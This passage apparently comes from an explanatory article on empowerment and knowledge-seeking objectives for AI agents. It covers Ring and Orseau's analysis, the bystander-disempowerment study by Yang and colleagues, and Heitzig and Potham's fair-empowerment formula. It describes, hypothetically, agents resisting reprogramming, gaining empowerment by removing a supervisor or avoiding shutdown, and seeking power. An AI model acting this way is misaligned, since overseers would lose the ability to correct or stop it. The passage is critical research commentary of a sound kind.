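Ring and Orseau also allowed the environment to change an agent's code. In one simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves the same as an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can collect the maximum reward from the box for as long as nobody alters it. The knowledge-seeking agent has goals beyond survival, but it too must prevent changes that would stop it from choosing actions intelligently. If this reasoning carries over to real systems, such an agent would not falsify its own observations, but it would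 still resist people who tried to reprogram it. Ring and Orseau conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for general AI, but they consider only whether the agent behaves as designed, not whether the design is good for anyone else.

### When an agent seeks control

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has an even more direct reason to resist interference. If it can carry out 16 plans with 16 different outcomes, it has 4 bits of empowerment. If a supervisor then blocks 12 of the plans, so that nothing happens when the agent tries them, five possible outcomes remain, or 2.32 bits. The agent would gain 1.68 bits by getting rid of the supervisor. A supervisor able to switch the agent off permanently could reduce its empowerment to zero.

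In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) cite work by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. An agent with an ordinary goal may therefore seek power because it helps achieve that goal, while an agent rewarded for empowerment seeks power for its own sake. The tendency to keep choices open follows mathematically from certain assumptions, but this doesn't show that a particular trained agent will seize control. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, the agent rewarded for empowerment never left its corner. A more capable agent with a better world model might act very differently, but the experiments described so far do not test this.

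A designer can instead reward an agent for increasing someone else's empowerment. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment, 2020) proposed this as a way to help people without guessing their goals. If a person's route is blocked, the assistant clears a path rather than carrying the person somewhere. The method worked with real users, though it could not outperform an assistant that knew what they wanted.

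Helping one person in this way can leave another with less control. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so other people can't arrange their own meetings. This can happen without intent to harm, because the assistant's objective doesn't include other people's options.

The team measured this on simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random:

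$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. A positive $D_B$ means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. This happened in 27–96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. Whether it did depended on the assistant's objective as well as the layout, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

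The paper also proves that such a loss must occur under certain conditions. Suppose that, compared with the reference assistant, the trained assistant makes the equivalent of ten more choices that help the user at the bystander's expense, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each. If all the trained assistant's other choices together give back at most 1.5 of the 2 or more bits lost, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem clarifies the mechanism, but its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The simulations are better evidence that the conditions can arise without anyone arranging them.

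Yang and colleagues have shown this only with simulated people who follow fixed rules. Real bystanders might complain, move the boxes back or change their plans. Losing empowerment is also not always harmful, since someone may lose access to a room they never wanted to enter.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting everyone. In their formula, a person who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The AI then combines the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ into

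$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The designer chooses $\xi$, and a larger value gives more weight to the least powerful. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits of power each give a total of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total falls to 0.91, although their bits still add up to 6. The AI therefore has little reason to help a powerful person at the expense of a weak one.

Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, because doing so preserves people's ability to reach their goals. They derive this from stylised situations and leave tests to a companion paper. The AI needs a model of how people behave when they have different goals, but it doesn't need to know what each person currently wants. If the model is wrong about what some people can do for themselves, the AI may give them help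 they don't need or fail to give them help they do need.
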